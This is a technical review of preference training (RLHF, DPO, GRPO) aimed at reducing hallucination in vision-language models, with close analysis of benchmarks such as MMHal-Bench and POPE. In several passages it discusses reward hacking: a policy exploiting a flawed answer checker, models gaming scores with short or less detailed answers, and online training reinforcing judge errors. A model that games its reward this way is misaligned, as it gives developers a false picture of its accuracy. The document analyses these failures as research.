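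Whatever defense developers choose, they need to check the policy with something other than the training reward, because a reward that is accurate on a test may still be unsafe to optimize. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a study of mathematics problems, found that fine-tuning a model to check answers made it accurate on a fixed test but open to exploitation during reinforcement learning, and training eventually collapsed. The researchers detected the problem by having GPT-4o assess answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint and comparing its assessments with the reward.

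For hallucination, people could do the same job by comparing the policy's answers with the starting model's. At about 33 cents per judgment, 500 comparisons at each of five checkpoints would cost about $825. If the reward kept rising while the policy won fewer comparisons, developers could go back to an earlier checkpoint.

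## Did LLaVA-RLHF hallucinate less?

LLaVA-RLHF was produced by applying preference training to LLaVA-SFT+, so comparing these two models shows the effect of that training. A comparison with the original LLaVA also includes the effect of better fine-tuning data. On MMHal-Bench, the hallucination benchmark that Sun and colleagues built, LLaVA-RLHF had a higher average score than LLaVA-SFT+ but hallucinated in slightly more answers.

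### How MMHal-Bench works

MMHal-Bench has 96 open-ended questions, each about a photograph. Twelve questions belong to each of eight types: attributes, absent objects, comparisons, counts, spatial relations, surroundings, descriptions of the whole image, and a mixed type that includes misread text. The questions about the strawberry jam and the oysters are examples. Sun and colleagues took the photographs from the validation and test sets of OpenImages, a public image collection, to avoid pictures that VLMs had seen in training.

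The paper's benchmark uses questions on which the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA hallucinated, which makes that model too weak a baseline. It scored 1.11 out of 6, below the smaller LLaVA's 1.55. The abstract reports a 60% improvement "over other baselines" without naming them. The larger LLaVA-RLHF scored 2.53, which is 63% above the smaller LLaVA but only 18% above InstructBLIP, the best model from other developers in the comparison.

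A text-only version of GPT-4 rates the answers. It receives the names of the objects in the photograph, the question, an answer written by a person and the model's answer, along with five worked examples. It then chooses a rating from this scale:

| Informativeness | With hallucination | Without hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Not informative | 0 | 3 |
| Somewhat informative | 1 | 4 |
| Very informative | 2 | 5 |
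| Very informative, with good analysis or reasoning | – | 6 |

An answer therefore gets 3 points for avoiding hallucination and up to 3 more for being informative. In one worked example, a model answers that it cannot tell which airport a photograph shows, and Sun and colleagues tell GPT-4 that this is not a hallucination. A model that replied "I can't tell" to all 96 questions should average about 3, more than any model they tested.

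One of their experiments suggests that models can benefit from this. Adding only the yes/no questions from VQA-v2 to the smaller LLaVA's fine-tuning data raised the model's MMHal-Bench score from 1.3 to 2.0 but lowered its helpfulness score on LLaVA-Bench from 81.0 to 30.4. The model had probably learned to give very short answers.

To check GPT-4's reliability as a judge, Sun and colleagues compared its verdicts with people's for answers from two models, the larger LLaVA and the 80-billion-parameter IDEFICS. GPT-4 and the people agreed on whether an answer contained a hallucination in 94% of cases. Sun and colleagues report no such check for LLaVA-RLHF.

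### A higher score without fewer hallucinations

We can use the scale to split each average score into points for avoiding hallucination and points for informativeness. The smaller LLaVA-RLHF, for example, hallucinated in 68% of its answers, or 65 of 96. The other 31 answers earned 3 points each for avoiding hallucination, which contributes 3 × 31/96 = 0.97 to its average of 2.05. The remaining 1.08 came from informativeness.

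| Model | Score | Answers with hallucination | Points for avoiding hallucination | Points for informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, 7B | 1.55 | 73 (76%) | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| LLaVA-SFT+, 7B | 1.76 | 64 (67%) | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| LLaVA-RLHF, 7B | 2.05 | 65 (68%) | 0.97 | 1.08 |
| LLaVA, 13B | 1.11 | 81 (84%) | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| LLaVA-SFT+, 13B | 2.43 | 53 (55%) | 1.34 | 1.09 |
| LLaVA-RLHF, 13B | 2.53 | 55 (57%) | 1.28 | 1.25 |

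Preference training improved only the informativeness of answers. The number of answers with a hallucination rose by 1 for the smaller model and 2 for the larger one. Better fine-tuning data reduced that number by 9 and 28, although the 28 is inflated because the larger LLaVA's mistakes determined which questions were included.

The benchmark is too small to show that preference training had no effect on hallucination. With 96 questions, each rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. If the two models' mistakes were independent, the difference between their rates would have a margin of error of about 13 or 14 points. The results would then be compatible with a true reduction of 12 points or an increase of 15. Both models answered the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison could narrow the range, but Sun and colleagues do not publish one.

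Results for individual question types are even less certain. On questions about absent objects, where preference training should help most, the larger model's score rose from 1.75 to 2.67, but the smaller model's fell from 2.08 to 1.83. The larger model's counting score also fell, from 3.25 to 2.25. Each type has only 12 questions, so a few different answers could produce changes like these.

### Fewer false "yes" answers

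POPE, the test of yes/no questions about objects, has far more questions and gives better evidence of a change. At first sight, preference training made the models worse: F1 fell from 82.7 to 81.5 for the smaller model and from 82.8 to 81.9 for the larger one. (The paper's introduction credits LLaVA-RLHF with 82.7, but in the results this is LLaVA-SFT+'s score.)

LLaVA-RLHF also said "yes" less often. Since half of POPE's questions concern objects that are present, we can use the accuracy and the share of "yes" answers to calculate how often each model made each kind of mistake. These figures are averages over POPE's three versions:

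| Model | Accuracy | "Yes" to an absent object | "No" to a present object |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-SFT+, 7B | 83.1% | 14.0% | 19.8% |
| LLaVA-RLHF, 7B | 82.9% | 8.9% | 25.3% |
| LLaVA-SFT+, 13B | 84.1% | 7.8% | 24.0% |
| LLaVA-RLHF, 13B | 83.8% | 5.2% | 27.2% |

LLaVA-RLHF reported about a third fewer objects that weren't in the image, which is a real reduction in hallucination. But it also missed more objects that were there, and its accuracy hardly changed. Preference training seems to have made the models less likely to answer "yes" without making them better at telling present objects from absent ones.

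Some of POPE's labels are wrong, which matters when F1 changes by only a point. *Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate* (2024) found a plate labeled as a bowl and a computer monitor labeled as a TV. A model that correctly says there is no bowl is marked wrong. The study also removed questions that even people found hard to judge, such as whether a table with only a bag on it is a dining table.

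### More helpful answers

The improvement is clearer on LLaVA-Bench. A GPT-4 judge rates answers from the VLM and from a text-only GPT-4, and the score is the VLM's rating as a percentage of GPT-4's. Preference training raised the smaller model's score from 86.3 to 94.1 and the larger model's from 85.2 to 95.6.

The gains were largest on questions that call for complex reasoning, where the scores rose from 95.0 to 109.5 and from 93.9 to 110.1. The training rules also rewarded longer answers to these questions. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that language models used as judges may favor long answers, so length may explain some of the gain. LLaVA-Bench also measures general quality, which can improve even when an answer still contains false statements.

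People preferred LLaVA-RLHF too. Three evaluators voted on pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them:

| Size | LLaVA-RLHF better | LLaVA-SFT+ better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 35 | 20 | 41 |
| 13B | 49 | 11 | 36 |

The result for the larger model is very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence for the smaller model is weaker than the published p-value of 0.022 suggests, since a two-sided sign test that excludes ties gives about 0.06.

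Sun and colleagues do not report what they asked the evaluators, but they cite the study as evidence that LLaVA-RLHF's answers are more helpful, so the evaluators may not have been looking for hallucinations. Each row adds up to 96, the number of questions in MMHal-Bench, so the evaluators may have judged answers to those questions. If so, they strongly preferred the larger LLaVA-RLHF even though GPT-4 had found hallucinations in two more of its answers.

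### Did captions make the difference?

Sun and colleagues tested factual augmentation by training the smaller model with and without it. The table also includes MMBench, a general test with 2,974 multiple-choice questions.

| Training | Reward model | MMHal-Bench | LLaVA-Bench | POPE (F1) | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | – | 1.8 | 86.3 | 82.7 | 52.1 |
| Plain RLHF | 7B | 1.8 | 87.8 | 82.7 | 50.8 |
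| Plain RLHF | 13B | 1.8 | 93.4 | 82.7 | 48.9 |
| Augmented RLHF | 13B | 2.1 | 94.1 | 81.5 | 51.4 |

Most of the improvement on LLaVA-Bench came from using a larger reward model, which needed no captions. Only the augmented version improved on MMHal-Bench. Sun and colleagues conclude that augmentation made the policy hallucinate less.

This conclusion is too strong. The augmented version hallucinated in one more answer than the fine-tuned model. It may still have hallucinated less than the plain version, whose longer answers could have raised its hallucination rate, but Sun and colleagues do not report that rate. The difference of 0.3 is also small for a test of 96 questions. If ratings vary by about 2 points between questions, an average rating has a standard error of about 0.2.

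The augmented version also used rule-based symbolic rewards, so captions were not the only difference. The paper does not say which of these rules, if any, applied to the plain version. If the plain version had no length penalty, adding one might have been enough to stop the policy from writing longer answers. The 2 points for a correct multiple-choice answer could explain why the MMBench score recovered from 48.9 to 51.4, because MMBench consists of multiple-choice questions. To isolate the effect of captions, researchers would have to train one policy with captions and no rules, and another with the rules and no captions.

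Filtering LLaVA's fine-tuning data with the augmented reward model barely changed MMHal-Bench scores, and it didn't improve helpfulness much either. LLaVA-Bench scores were between 81.2 and 81.8, depending on how much data Sun and colleagues discarded, compared with 81.0 for the original LLaVA. Plain RLHF on the original LLaVA, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, raised LLaVA-Bench to 85.4 but MMHal-Bench only from 1.3 to 1.4. So reinforcement learning improved helpfulness more than filtering did, but neither improved the hallucination score much.

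### Results from other researchers

In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had people mark the hallucinations in answers from LLaVA-RLHF and other models. They were developing a competing method, but they applied the same tests to all the models. For one test, MMHal-Bench, people instead of GPT-4 decided whether each answer contained a hallucination. Another, MHumanEval, added 50 detailed image descriptions to the 96 MMHal-Bench questions. If people labeled the 96 answers once for both tests, subtracting the MMHal-Bench results from the MHumanEval results gives the hallucination rate for the 50 descriptions alone.

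They also used Object HalBench, which applies the idea behind CHAIR to descriptions of COCO images. The table shows hallucination rates, so lower is better. LLaVA-1.5 had no preference training.

| Test | LLaVA | LLaVA-RLHF | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMHal-Bench answers, judged by people | 70.8% | 65.6% | 52.1% |
| The 50 detailed descriptions, judged by people | 100% | 86% | 78% |
| Object HalBench, share of descriptions | 63.0% | 38.1% | 46.3% |
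| Object HalBench, share of mentioned objects | 29.5% | 18.9% | 22.6% |

LLaVA-RLHF hallucinated less than the original LLaVA on every test, but the size of the improvement varied widely. It made far fewer mistakes about common objects in its descriptions. When people checked for errors of every kind, they still found at least one in 43 of its 50 descriptions. On MMHal-Bench, people found hallucinations in only five fewer answers from LLaVA-RLHF than from LLaVA, a difference that could be due to chance.

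Yu, Yao and colleagues did not test LLaVA-SFT+, so these comparisons show the combined effect of better fine-tuning data and preference training. The results for LLaVA-1.5 suggest how much fine-tuning alone can help. LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated in fewer answers than LLaVA-RLHF when people checked for every kind of error, though it more often mentioned common objects that were not in the image.

LLaVA-RLHF was also less prone than LLaVA-1.5 to hallucinate objects typical of a scene. Yu, Yao and colleagues took the ten most frequent objects in each of four settings, such as kitchens and streets, and measured how much more often each model hallucinated them in that setting than in images generally. The average increase was 5.2 percentage points for LLaVA-RLHF and 9.2 for LLaVA-1.5.

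LLaVA-RLHF's long answers remained a weakness. When asked about a photograph of a dog watching television, it also described two people, two remote controls, a chair and a bowl. The researchers use this answer to show how confidently it can describe objects that aren't there. They also found its answers to simple questions unusually engaging, but often padded with irrelevant or doubtful remarks.

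They also trained another VLM, Muffin, on 2,200 of LLaVA-RLHF's hallucination preferences, using a method without a separate reward model. Training on just 200 of their own examples, in which people had corrected the false parts of an answer, lowered the hallucination rate about as much. This suggests that LLaVA-RLHF's labels were an inefficient way to teach grounding. But the corrected answers came from Muffin, so they also matched its mistakes better than answers from LLaVA would.

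Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, tested the larger LLaVA-RLHF again. Their figures for Object HalBench and MHumanEval are identical to the earlier ones, so they don't count as independent confirmation, but the other results add information:

| Test | LLaVA-RLHF, 13B | LLaVA-1.5, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| MMHal-Bench, score | 2.02 | 1.86 |
| MMHal-Bench, answers with hallucination | 62.5% | 63.5% |
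| AMBER, accuracy on yes/no questions | 79.7% | 73.5% |
| RefoMB, wins against GPT-4V on trustworthiness | 26.3% | 36.9% |

RefoMB compares a model's free-form answers with those of GPT-4V, OpenAI's VLM at the time, using a detailed written description of each image as a reference. LLaVA-RLHF won a smaller share of these comparisons than any other model Yu, Zhang and colleagues tested, although they used only 99 prompts. This result and LLaVA-RLHF's better one on AMBER fit the pattern in the other tests, where it did well on yes/no questions about objects but still made many false claims in longer answers.

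### Problems with MMHal-Bench

The same model scored 2.53 on MMHal-Bench with a 57% hallucination rate in Sun and colleagues' test, and 2.02 with a 62.5% rate in the later one. One possible reason is that the tests used different versions of GPT-4 for scoring. *SHIELD* (2025) reports that gpt-4-0314, the version Sun and colleagues used, is no longer supported, so it used a newer version to score both its own method and the baseline.

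A more basic problem is that GPT-4 judges the answers without access to the images. Yu, Yao and colleagues concluded that it could not reliably detect hallucinations on MMHal-Bench because the written information about the images is incomplete. If an answer mentions a person in the background but the object list and the human answer do not, GPT-4 cannot check whether the person is there. The researchers therefore used GPT-4 only to rate informativeness, on which LLaVA-RLHF scored 39.9, above LLaVA (31.9) and LLaVA-1.5 (39.2).

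*Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) reports a manual check in which researchers disagreed with about 20% of the GPT-4 scores they examined. GPT-4 accepted some answers with hallucinations, rejected some valid ones, and often underrated helpfulness. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 94% agreement that Sun and colleagues found, which covers only whether an answer hallucinated. The manual check covered the whole score and examined common wins and losses rather than a random sample.

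Errors at that rate would make progress harder to detect. If GPT-4 misjudged 20% of hallucinated answers and 20% of accurate ones, a true drop of 10 percentage points in the hallucination rate would appear as only 6 points. That is less than half the margin of error for comparing two models on 96 questions.

In response, *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* introduced MMHALBench-Vision, which keeps the same instructions and scale but has GPT-4o judge the answers with the image in view. The text-only test is still in use, though. *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026) uses the original instructions with a smaller judge, GPT-4.1 mini, and gives a score of 0 whenever a program can't extract a valid rating from the judge's output. The model's answer then counts as a hallucination even if it describes the photograph accurately. Scores from different judges are therefore not directly comparable,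 and a new model that scores 2.6 has not necessarily outperformed LLaVA-RLHF, which scored 2.53.

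## Is online reinforcement learning better than offline preference optimization?

LLaVA-RLHF used PPO, but most later projects that trained VLMs on preference pairs to reduce hallucination switched to direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO needs no separate reward model, and the VLM generates no new answers during training. Published experiments don't settle which approach reduces hallucination more, but they suggest that DPO works much better when the model being trained wrote the answers in the preference pairs. However, the most direct tests of this used LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023.

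### How DPO replaces the reward model

PPO and DPO pursue the same objective, which is a high reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, set out how DPO follows from it. The policy that maximizes this objective gives each answer the following probability:

π*(answer) = π_ref(answer) × exp(r / β) / Z

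Here r is the answer's reward, and π_ref is the starting model, which DPO papers call the reference model. Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all answers to the same image and prompt add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives:

r = β log(π*(answer) / π_ref(answer)) + β log Z

A policy's probabilities therefore imply a reward for every answer. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels out. Putting the implied rewards into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

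loss = −log σ(β log[π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred)] − β log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)])

Suppose training has made the preferred answer 20 times as likely as it was under the reference model, and the rejected answer half as likely. With β = 0.1, the implied rewards are 0.30 and −0.07. These rewards give the preference label a probability of σ(0.37), or 59%, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.53. Calculating the loss requires only the probabilities of two answers that are already in the dataset, so training needs no reward model, value model or sampling loop.

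The loss depends only on the gap between the two implied rewards, so training can reduce the loss even when both answers become less likely, for example if the preferred answer becomes half as likely and the rejected answer a twentieth as likely. The lost probability goes to unlabeled answers, which may also contain hallucinations.

### The algorithm and the data are separate choices

Comparisons between PPO and DPO often mix two questions: which algorithm updates the policy, and who wrote the answers it learns from. PPO and GRPO learn from the policy's own recent answers, because sampling them is part of the algorithm. DPO accepts answers from anywhere. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, sort earlier DPO datasets by the source of their answers. The table gives an example of each kind:

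| Dataset | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| POVID | A reference answer | The same answer with inserted errors | The model might never make these errors |
| RLHF-V | A model's answer after a person corrected it | The original answer | The model might never write the correction |
| RLAIF-V | The model's own answer with fewer errors | The model's own answer with more errors | Both answers may share a hallucination |

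Researchers use "on-policy" in two senses. In reinforcement learning, answers are on-policy if the current policy generated them, so they become slightly off-policy with each update. Yang and colleagues instead call an answer on-policy if the reference model assigns it a probability above a small threshold. Under this definition, a fixed dataset can remain on-policy throughout DPO training.

For the second definition, any useful threshold would have to take the answer's length into account. If a model gives each token of its own 100-token answer a probability of 0.7, the whole answer has a probability of about 3 in 10 quadrillion.

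### Why an unlikely answer teaches little

The formula for the best policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities, so an answer that starts out extremely unlikely can stay unlikely even if its reward is high. Suppose a corrected answer's reward is 2 points higher than a hallucinated one's. With β = 0.1, ideal training multiplies the corrected answer's probability relative to the hallucinated one by e^20, or about 485 million. This puts the corrected answer far ahead if the hallucinated one started out 1,000 times as likely, but if the hallucinated one started out 100 billion times as likely, it is still about 200 times as likely after training.

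Neither DPO nor PPO can learn an answer that has zero probability under the reference model. Yang and colleagues describe this as a problem only for DPO, because PPO samples its own answers, but the PPO policy would never sample such an answer. PPO's advantage is that it doesn't use training time on these answers.

DPO's gradient shows what happens in less extreme cases. Each pair's influence on the update is proportional to this weight:

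weight = σ(implied reward of rejected answer − implied reward of preferred answer)

The weight starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the policy learns to separate the two answers. Suppose another model wrote a preferred answer of 100 tokens, and the policy gives each token a probability of 0.3, versus 0.7 for tokens in its own answers. Once training raises 0.3 to 0.4, the answer's implied reward is 0.1 × 100 × log(0.4/0.3), or about 2.9. Even if the rejected answer's probability hasn't changed, the weight has dropped to 0.05. The pair now has almost no effect on training, although the policy would still hardly ever write the preferred answer.

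*P2-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger version of this argument, claiming that a near-zero reference probability makes the implied reward infinite and reduces the weight to zero. But the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so both give any answer the same probability and the weight starts at 0.5. The weight shrinks only as training makes the preferred answer more likely or the rejected one less likely.

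The argument is also weaker for small corrections. If a person changes only the position of the cat's paws, the rest of the answer was already likely under the policy, and training has to make only a few words more likely. This may be why 200 corrected answers from RLHF-V reduced hallucination about as much as 2,200 of LLaVA-RLHF's preferences. The argument applies best to answers that a person or another model wrote from scratch.

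Suppose a VLM's most likely next word for a plate of five oysters is "three", and it is trained on an outside answer that says "five". Yu, Xu and colleagues prove that this update does not help other correct words, such as "several", catch up with "three", and they conclude that the hallucination stays dominant. But the proof does not cover "five", the word being trained, which could still overtake "three".

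The rejected answer matters too. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* describes how inserting errors token by token can produce nonsensical text. The model was already unlikely to write such text, so learning to avoid it would change little.

### Testing who wrote the answers

Two experiments kept DPO and changed the source of the answers, both with LLaVA-1.5-7B as the policy.

Yu, Xu and colleagues first trained their model to prefer reference answers over its own hallucinated ones. In a second round, they sampled five new answers to each prompt, and a classifier picked one without hallucinations as the preferred answer and one with hallucinations as the rejected one. For comparison, they repeated the second round with reference answers in place of the sampled preferred answers.

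*Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (Nam and Jeong, 2026) introduced ViPSy. The policy describes an image eight times, and an image generator draws a new picture from each description. A larger VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, lists what each new picture shares with the original and combines these lists into a short set of visual cues. The policy then writes eight answers with the cues in its prompt, and the larger VLM picks the best-grounded and worst-grounded answers. DPO trains the policy on this pair, with the cues removed from the prompt. For comparison, GPT-5 mini, Qwen3-VL-30B or Qwen2.5-VL-72B wrote the eight answers in place of the policy, using the same kind of cues.

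In the table, lower is better. Nam and Jeong's figure is an average of five hallucination scores from Object HalBench and AMBER.

| Study | Measure | Before this training | Answers from other sources | The model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu, Xu and colleagues | Object HalBench, descriptions with hallucination | 48.7% | 24.3% | 13.7% |
| Yu, Xu and colleagues | MMHal-Bench, answers with hallucination | 50% | 48% | 34% |
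| Nam and Jeong | Average of five scores | 25.2 | 11.2 to 16.0 | 3.7 |

Training on the model's own answers worked better in both experiments. On Object HalBench, the difference in the first study was about 32 of 300 descriptions, which is too large to be explained by the choice of test images. The difference could still vary between training runs.

Training on answers from other sources still helped. It halved the hallucination rate on Object HalBench in one study and reduced the average score by 37% to 56% in the other. These results contradict the claim that DPO cannot learn from such data, at least if the claim is taken literally. In the first study, the rejected answers were still the model's own, so training could suppress its actual mistakes even when the preferred answers were hard to learn.

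Nam and Jeong's result has another possible explanation. If a strong VLM writes eight answers with helpful cues, even the worst may contain few errors. The preferred and rejected answers would then differ mainly in wording, and DPO would teach the model little about hallucination. LLaVA-1.5's own eight answers probably vary more in accuracy. The first study doesn't have this problem because it changed only the preferred answers.

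The source of the answers mattered more than the visual cues. Training on pairs of the policy's own answers still lowered the average to 7.1 without cues.

### Making corrections easier to learn

When both answers in a preference pair come from the model itself, they may contain the same mistake. Yang and colleagues try to combine the model's own answers with outside corrections in a method called OPA-DPO. The policy answers questions about images, and GPT-4V rates how severe the hallucination in each sentence is and rewrites the wrong sentences with as few changes as possible. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the policy on the corrected answers and some reference answers. DPO starts from this fine-tuned model and also uses it as the reference model, so the corrections are no longer unlikely outputs.

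Yang and colleagues report that training LLaVA-1.5-7B with OPA-DPO on 4,800 examples gave a hallucination rate 13% lower on AMBER and 5% lower on Object HalBench than the best earlier method, which used 16,000. This comparison doesn't show how much the fine-tuning step contributed, because OPA-DPO also gives more weight to badly hallucinated sentences and adds pairs with distorted images. In a separate test on LLaVA-1.5-13B with the same 4,800 examples, including the fine-tuning step improved the results.

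The fine-tuning step could again teach the model to guess, by having it imitate details it can't see. *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with LLaVA-1.5-7B, fine-tuned on 10,000 descriptions by Qwen3-VL-8B, a much stronger model. The share of LLaVA's AMBER descriptions with a hallucination rose from 31.2% to 62.7%. Longer descriptions would explain part of the increase, but the share of mentioned objects that were wrong also rose, from 7.6% to 9.2%. OPA-DPO's corrections carry less of this risk because they keep most of the policy's own text.

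### Repeating DPO with new answers

Developers can also run DPO online by sampling new answers from the current policy during training. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*, a 2024 study from Apple, compared offline and online DPO on LLaVA 1.6. For online DPO, the 34-billion-parameter version of LLaVA 1.6 judged pairs of answers sampled from the policy. A mixed version used either a pair from the fixed dataset or a newly sampled pair, with equal probability. The researchers concluded that mixing helps in some cases, particularly when the two kinds of data improve different things.

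Chen and colleagues extended repeated DPO with OSCAR, which trains in three rounds of 120,000 pairs. OSCAR builds on the finding that LLaVA-1.5 often mentions an absent object in a description but correctly denies its presence when asked. They took descriptions of 500 images, asked the model about each hallucinated object and deleted those it denied, which cut the share of descriptions with a hallucination from 49% to 36%. They did not ask about real objects, so the test doesn't show how many of those the model would also have denied.

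OSCAR builds a description one sentence at a time, trying several continuations at each point. The policy estimates the probability that each sentence mentions only things in the image. OSCAR also completes the description and scores its writing quality, but only if every object it recognizes in the text is among COCO's labels for the image. DPO then trains the policy on the best and worst complete descriptions, and on pairs that share an opening but continue with a better or worse sentence.

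Over three rounds, the share of Object HalBench descriptions with a hallucination fell from 49.0% to 27.6% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 44.8% to 5.4% for the 13-billion-parameter model. For the smaller model, the first round lowered the share by 17 percentage points and the third by only one.

The model's self-assessment was not enough to achieve this. In a one-round test on the smaller model, the hallucination rate was 32.0% with the full method and 45.6% without the score that depends on COCO's labels. The "self-calibration" therefore relies heavily on human labels. Object HalBench also uses COCO's object categories, so the reward closely resembles the test.

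Another result raises doubts about how much DPO itself contributed. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B to imitate 10,000 of OSCAR's preferred answers, without using any rejected answers. The fine-tuned model hallucinated in 15.4% of its descriptions on AMBER, compared with 17.2% after three rounds of DPO. The preferred answers may have come from a model that DPO had already improved, but the result suggests that good training answers can matter more than the algorithm.

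### Fewer false objects, but also fewer true ones

The hallucination rates leave out how much of an image the models describe. Long and colleagues' main measure accounts for both accuracy and coverage by taking their harmonic mean. Applying approximately the same formula to the AMBER results that Yu, Xu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues report for LLaVA-1.5-7B gives a less impressive picture:

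| Model | Mentioned objects that are wrong | Present objects mentioned | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, as tested by Yu, Xu and colleagues | 7.7% | 51.6% | 66.2 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.0% | 50.4% | 66.3 |
| OPA-DPO | 2.6% | 45.5% | 62.0 |
| Yu, Xu and colleagues' method | 2.4% | 48.6% | 64.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, as tested by Chen and colleagues | 7.6% | 49.6% | 64.5 |
| OSCAR | 4.5% | 45.7% | 61.8 |

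All four methods reduced false objects, but none clearly improved the combined score, and OPA-DPO and OSCAR lowered it. Changes in coverage affect this score more than changes in the other figure because coverage is the lower of the two. A developer who cares only about false claims would still choose these models over the original. But part of their improvement came from mentioning less, as it did for some of the policies Long and colleagues trained with GRPO.

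### DPO and GRPO on the same model

Long and colleagues come closest to directly comparing DPO and reinforcement learning on a current type of model. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with several versions of each. The description scores in the table are the combined measure, and mDPO is a version of DPO that also compares original images with distorted ones.

| Training | AMBER descriptions | COCO descriptions | AMBER yes/no accuracy |
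|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 73.2 | 83.9% |
| DPO | 77.7 | 74.8 | 71.8% |
| mDPO | 76.3 | 74.2 | 82.9% |
| OPA-DPO | 67.8 | 72.2 | 85.4% |
| GRPO | 69.9 | 66.5 | 83.8% |
| DAPO | 61.1 | 51.8 | 83.1% |
| SCAPO | 82.8 | 79.6 | 87.4% |

Plain DPO slightly improved descriptions but made yes/no answers much worse. GRPO and DAPO made descriptions worse. SCAPO, which gives each part of a sentence its own reward, did best on all three measures.

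The GRPO and DAPO policies also left out detail on another test, FaithScore. A language model counted an average of 41.6 separate facts in the untrained model's detailed answers, 31.7 after GRPO and 24.3 after DAPO. SCAPO kept the number about the same.

Long and colleagues conclude that one reward per answer is too coarse for hallucination, but that can't be the whole explanation. A DPO label also applies to a whole answer, and plain DPO did not lower the combined score. OPA-DPO weights sentences differently, and it did worse than plain DPO.

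DPO can be more precise than its labels suggest when both answers in a preference pair begin with the same words, because the probabilities of those words cancel exactly in the loss. If both answers describe the black couch and first differ about the cat's paws, DPO leaves "black" alone and changes the words from the first difference onward. Minimal corrections therefore help target the mistake, but the model may assign them low probability. OSCAR's pairs with a shared opening also target the mistake, and they avoid this problem because the policy wrote both continuations. Two independently sampled answers usually diverge within a few words, so little of the loss cancels.

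Despite its high score, SCAPO mainly taught the policy to describe more at the same level of accuracy. On AMBER, the share of objects in the image that the policy mentioned rose from 64.0% to 73.2%, while the share of mentioned objects that were wrong barely changed, from 4.9% to 4.8%. On COCO, though, false objects fell somewhat, from 15.1% to 13.4%.

Most of SCAPO's gain on yes/no questions came from having the model describe the image first and then answer with that description in the prompt. This alone raised the untrained model's accuracy from 83.9% to 86.9%, and training with SCAPO added only half a percentage point more.

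### Computing costs and the need for a judge

DPO needs much less memory than PPO with a separate reward model. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, the weights of DPO's policy and reference model take up 28 gigabytes, or 14 if the two share weights. The four models in the smaller LLaVA-RLHF take up 80 gigabytes, or 40 with sharing. GRPO can use as little memory for weights as DPO if it doesn't need a reward model. In Long and colleagues' experiments, a program looked up objects in a table of labels, so GRPO also needed only the policy and the reference model.

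Much of the training time in reinforcement learning goes to generating answers, whereas DPO on an existing dataset doesn't require generating any. LLaVA-RLHF's training generated about 288,000 answers. Long and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of 128 prompts at each of 312 steps, or about 319,000 in total.

But the savings shrink when developers create pairs from the model's own answers. If each of ViPSy's 7,000 pairs comes from a different image, the method requires 56,000 generated images, 112,000 descriptions and answers from the policy, and about 70,000 calls to a 72-billion-parameter judge. OSCAR explores several continuations of every sentence to produce its 360,000 pairs. Either method could take more compute than a short PPO run. Developers can still reuse the pairs, and can run generation and training at different times on different machines.

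DPO still needs a trustworthy judge when the model writes its own answers. Yu, Xu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter VLM to classify answers as hallucinated or not, using 8,400 answers labeled by DeepSeek-V3. Like LLaVA-RLHF's augmented reward model, the classifier is given information that the policy lacks, in this case the correct answer. They discarded prompts for which all five answers fell into the same category. Keeping those prompts nearly doubled the data but raised the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench from 34% to 65%, so training a model to prefer the better of two hallucinated answers is apparently harmful.

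DPO can use a slower judge than the reward model in PPO because the judge labels the data before training. People can also check those labels before they affect the policy. Nam and Jeong found that two other VLMs agreed with their default judge on 98.4% and 95.8% of its choices. This agreement is reassuring, but all three could still miss the same errors.

### Which approach is more exposed to reward hacking?

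Unlike PPO and GRPO, DPO with a fixed dataset can't search for new answers that exploit a judge's mistakes. It can still learn a misleading pattern from the preference pairs, such as a preference for vague answers, and exaggerate it. Text-only studies have also found over-optimization in methods of this type.

Online DPO lies between online reinforcement learning and offline preference optimization. The policy writes new answers, the judge labels them, and the next round reinforces whatever the judge preferred. If the judge fails to detect wrong positions, for example, each round can favor fluent answers that contain them. This risk is greatest when the policy judges its own answers, as in part of OSCAR, because the model misses the same errors when judging as when writing. Pausing between rounds at least gives people a chance to inspect the new pairs.

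The choice of algorithm therefore affects when a bad judgment does damage more than whether it can. In Long and colleagues' study, GRPO policies learned from human-checked labels to include less in their answers, and DPO made yes/no answers worse even though it used no reward model.

### What a fair comparison would require

None of these studies clearly keeps the base model, labels and computing time the same when comparing DPO with PPO or GRPO. Long and colleagues used the same base model for both methods, but Qwen3.6-27B labeled the pairs for DPO, while GRPO used their dataset of object labels. They don't report how much computing DPO used. They also call DPO "off-policy", although its pairs came from Qwen2.5-VL-7B's own answers, so the study doesn't compare training on the model's own answers with training on outside ones.

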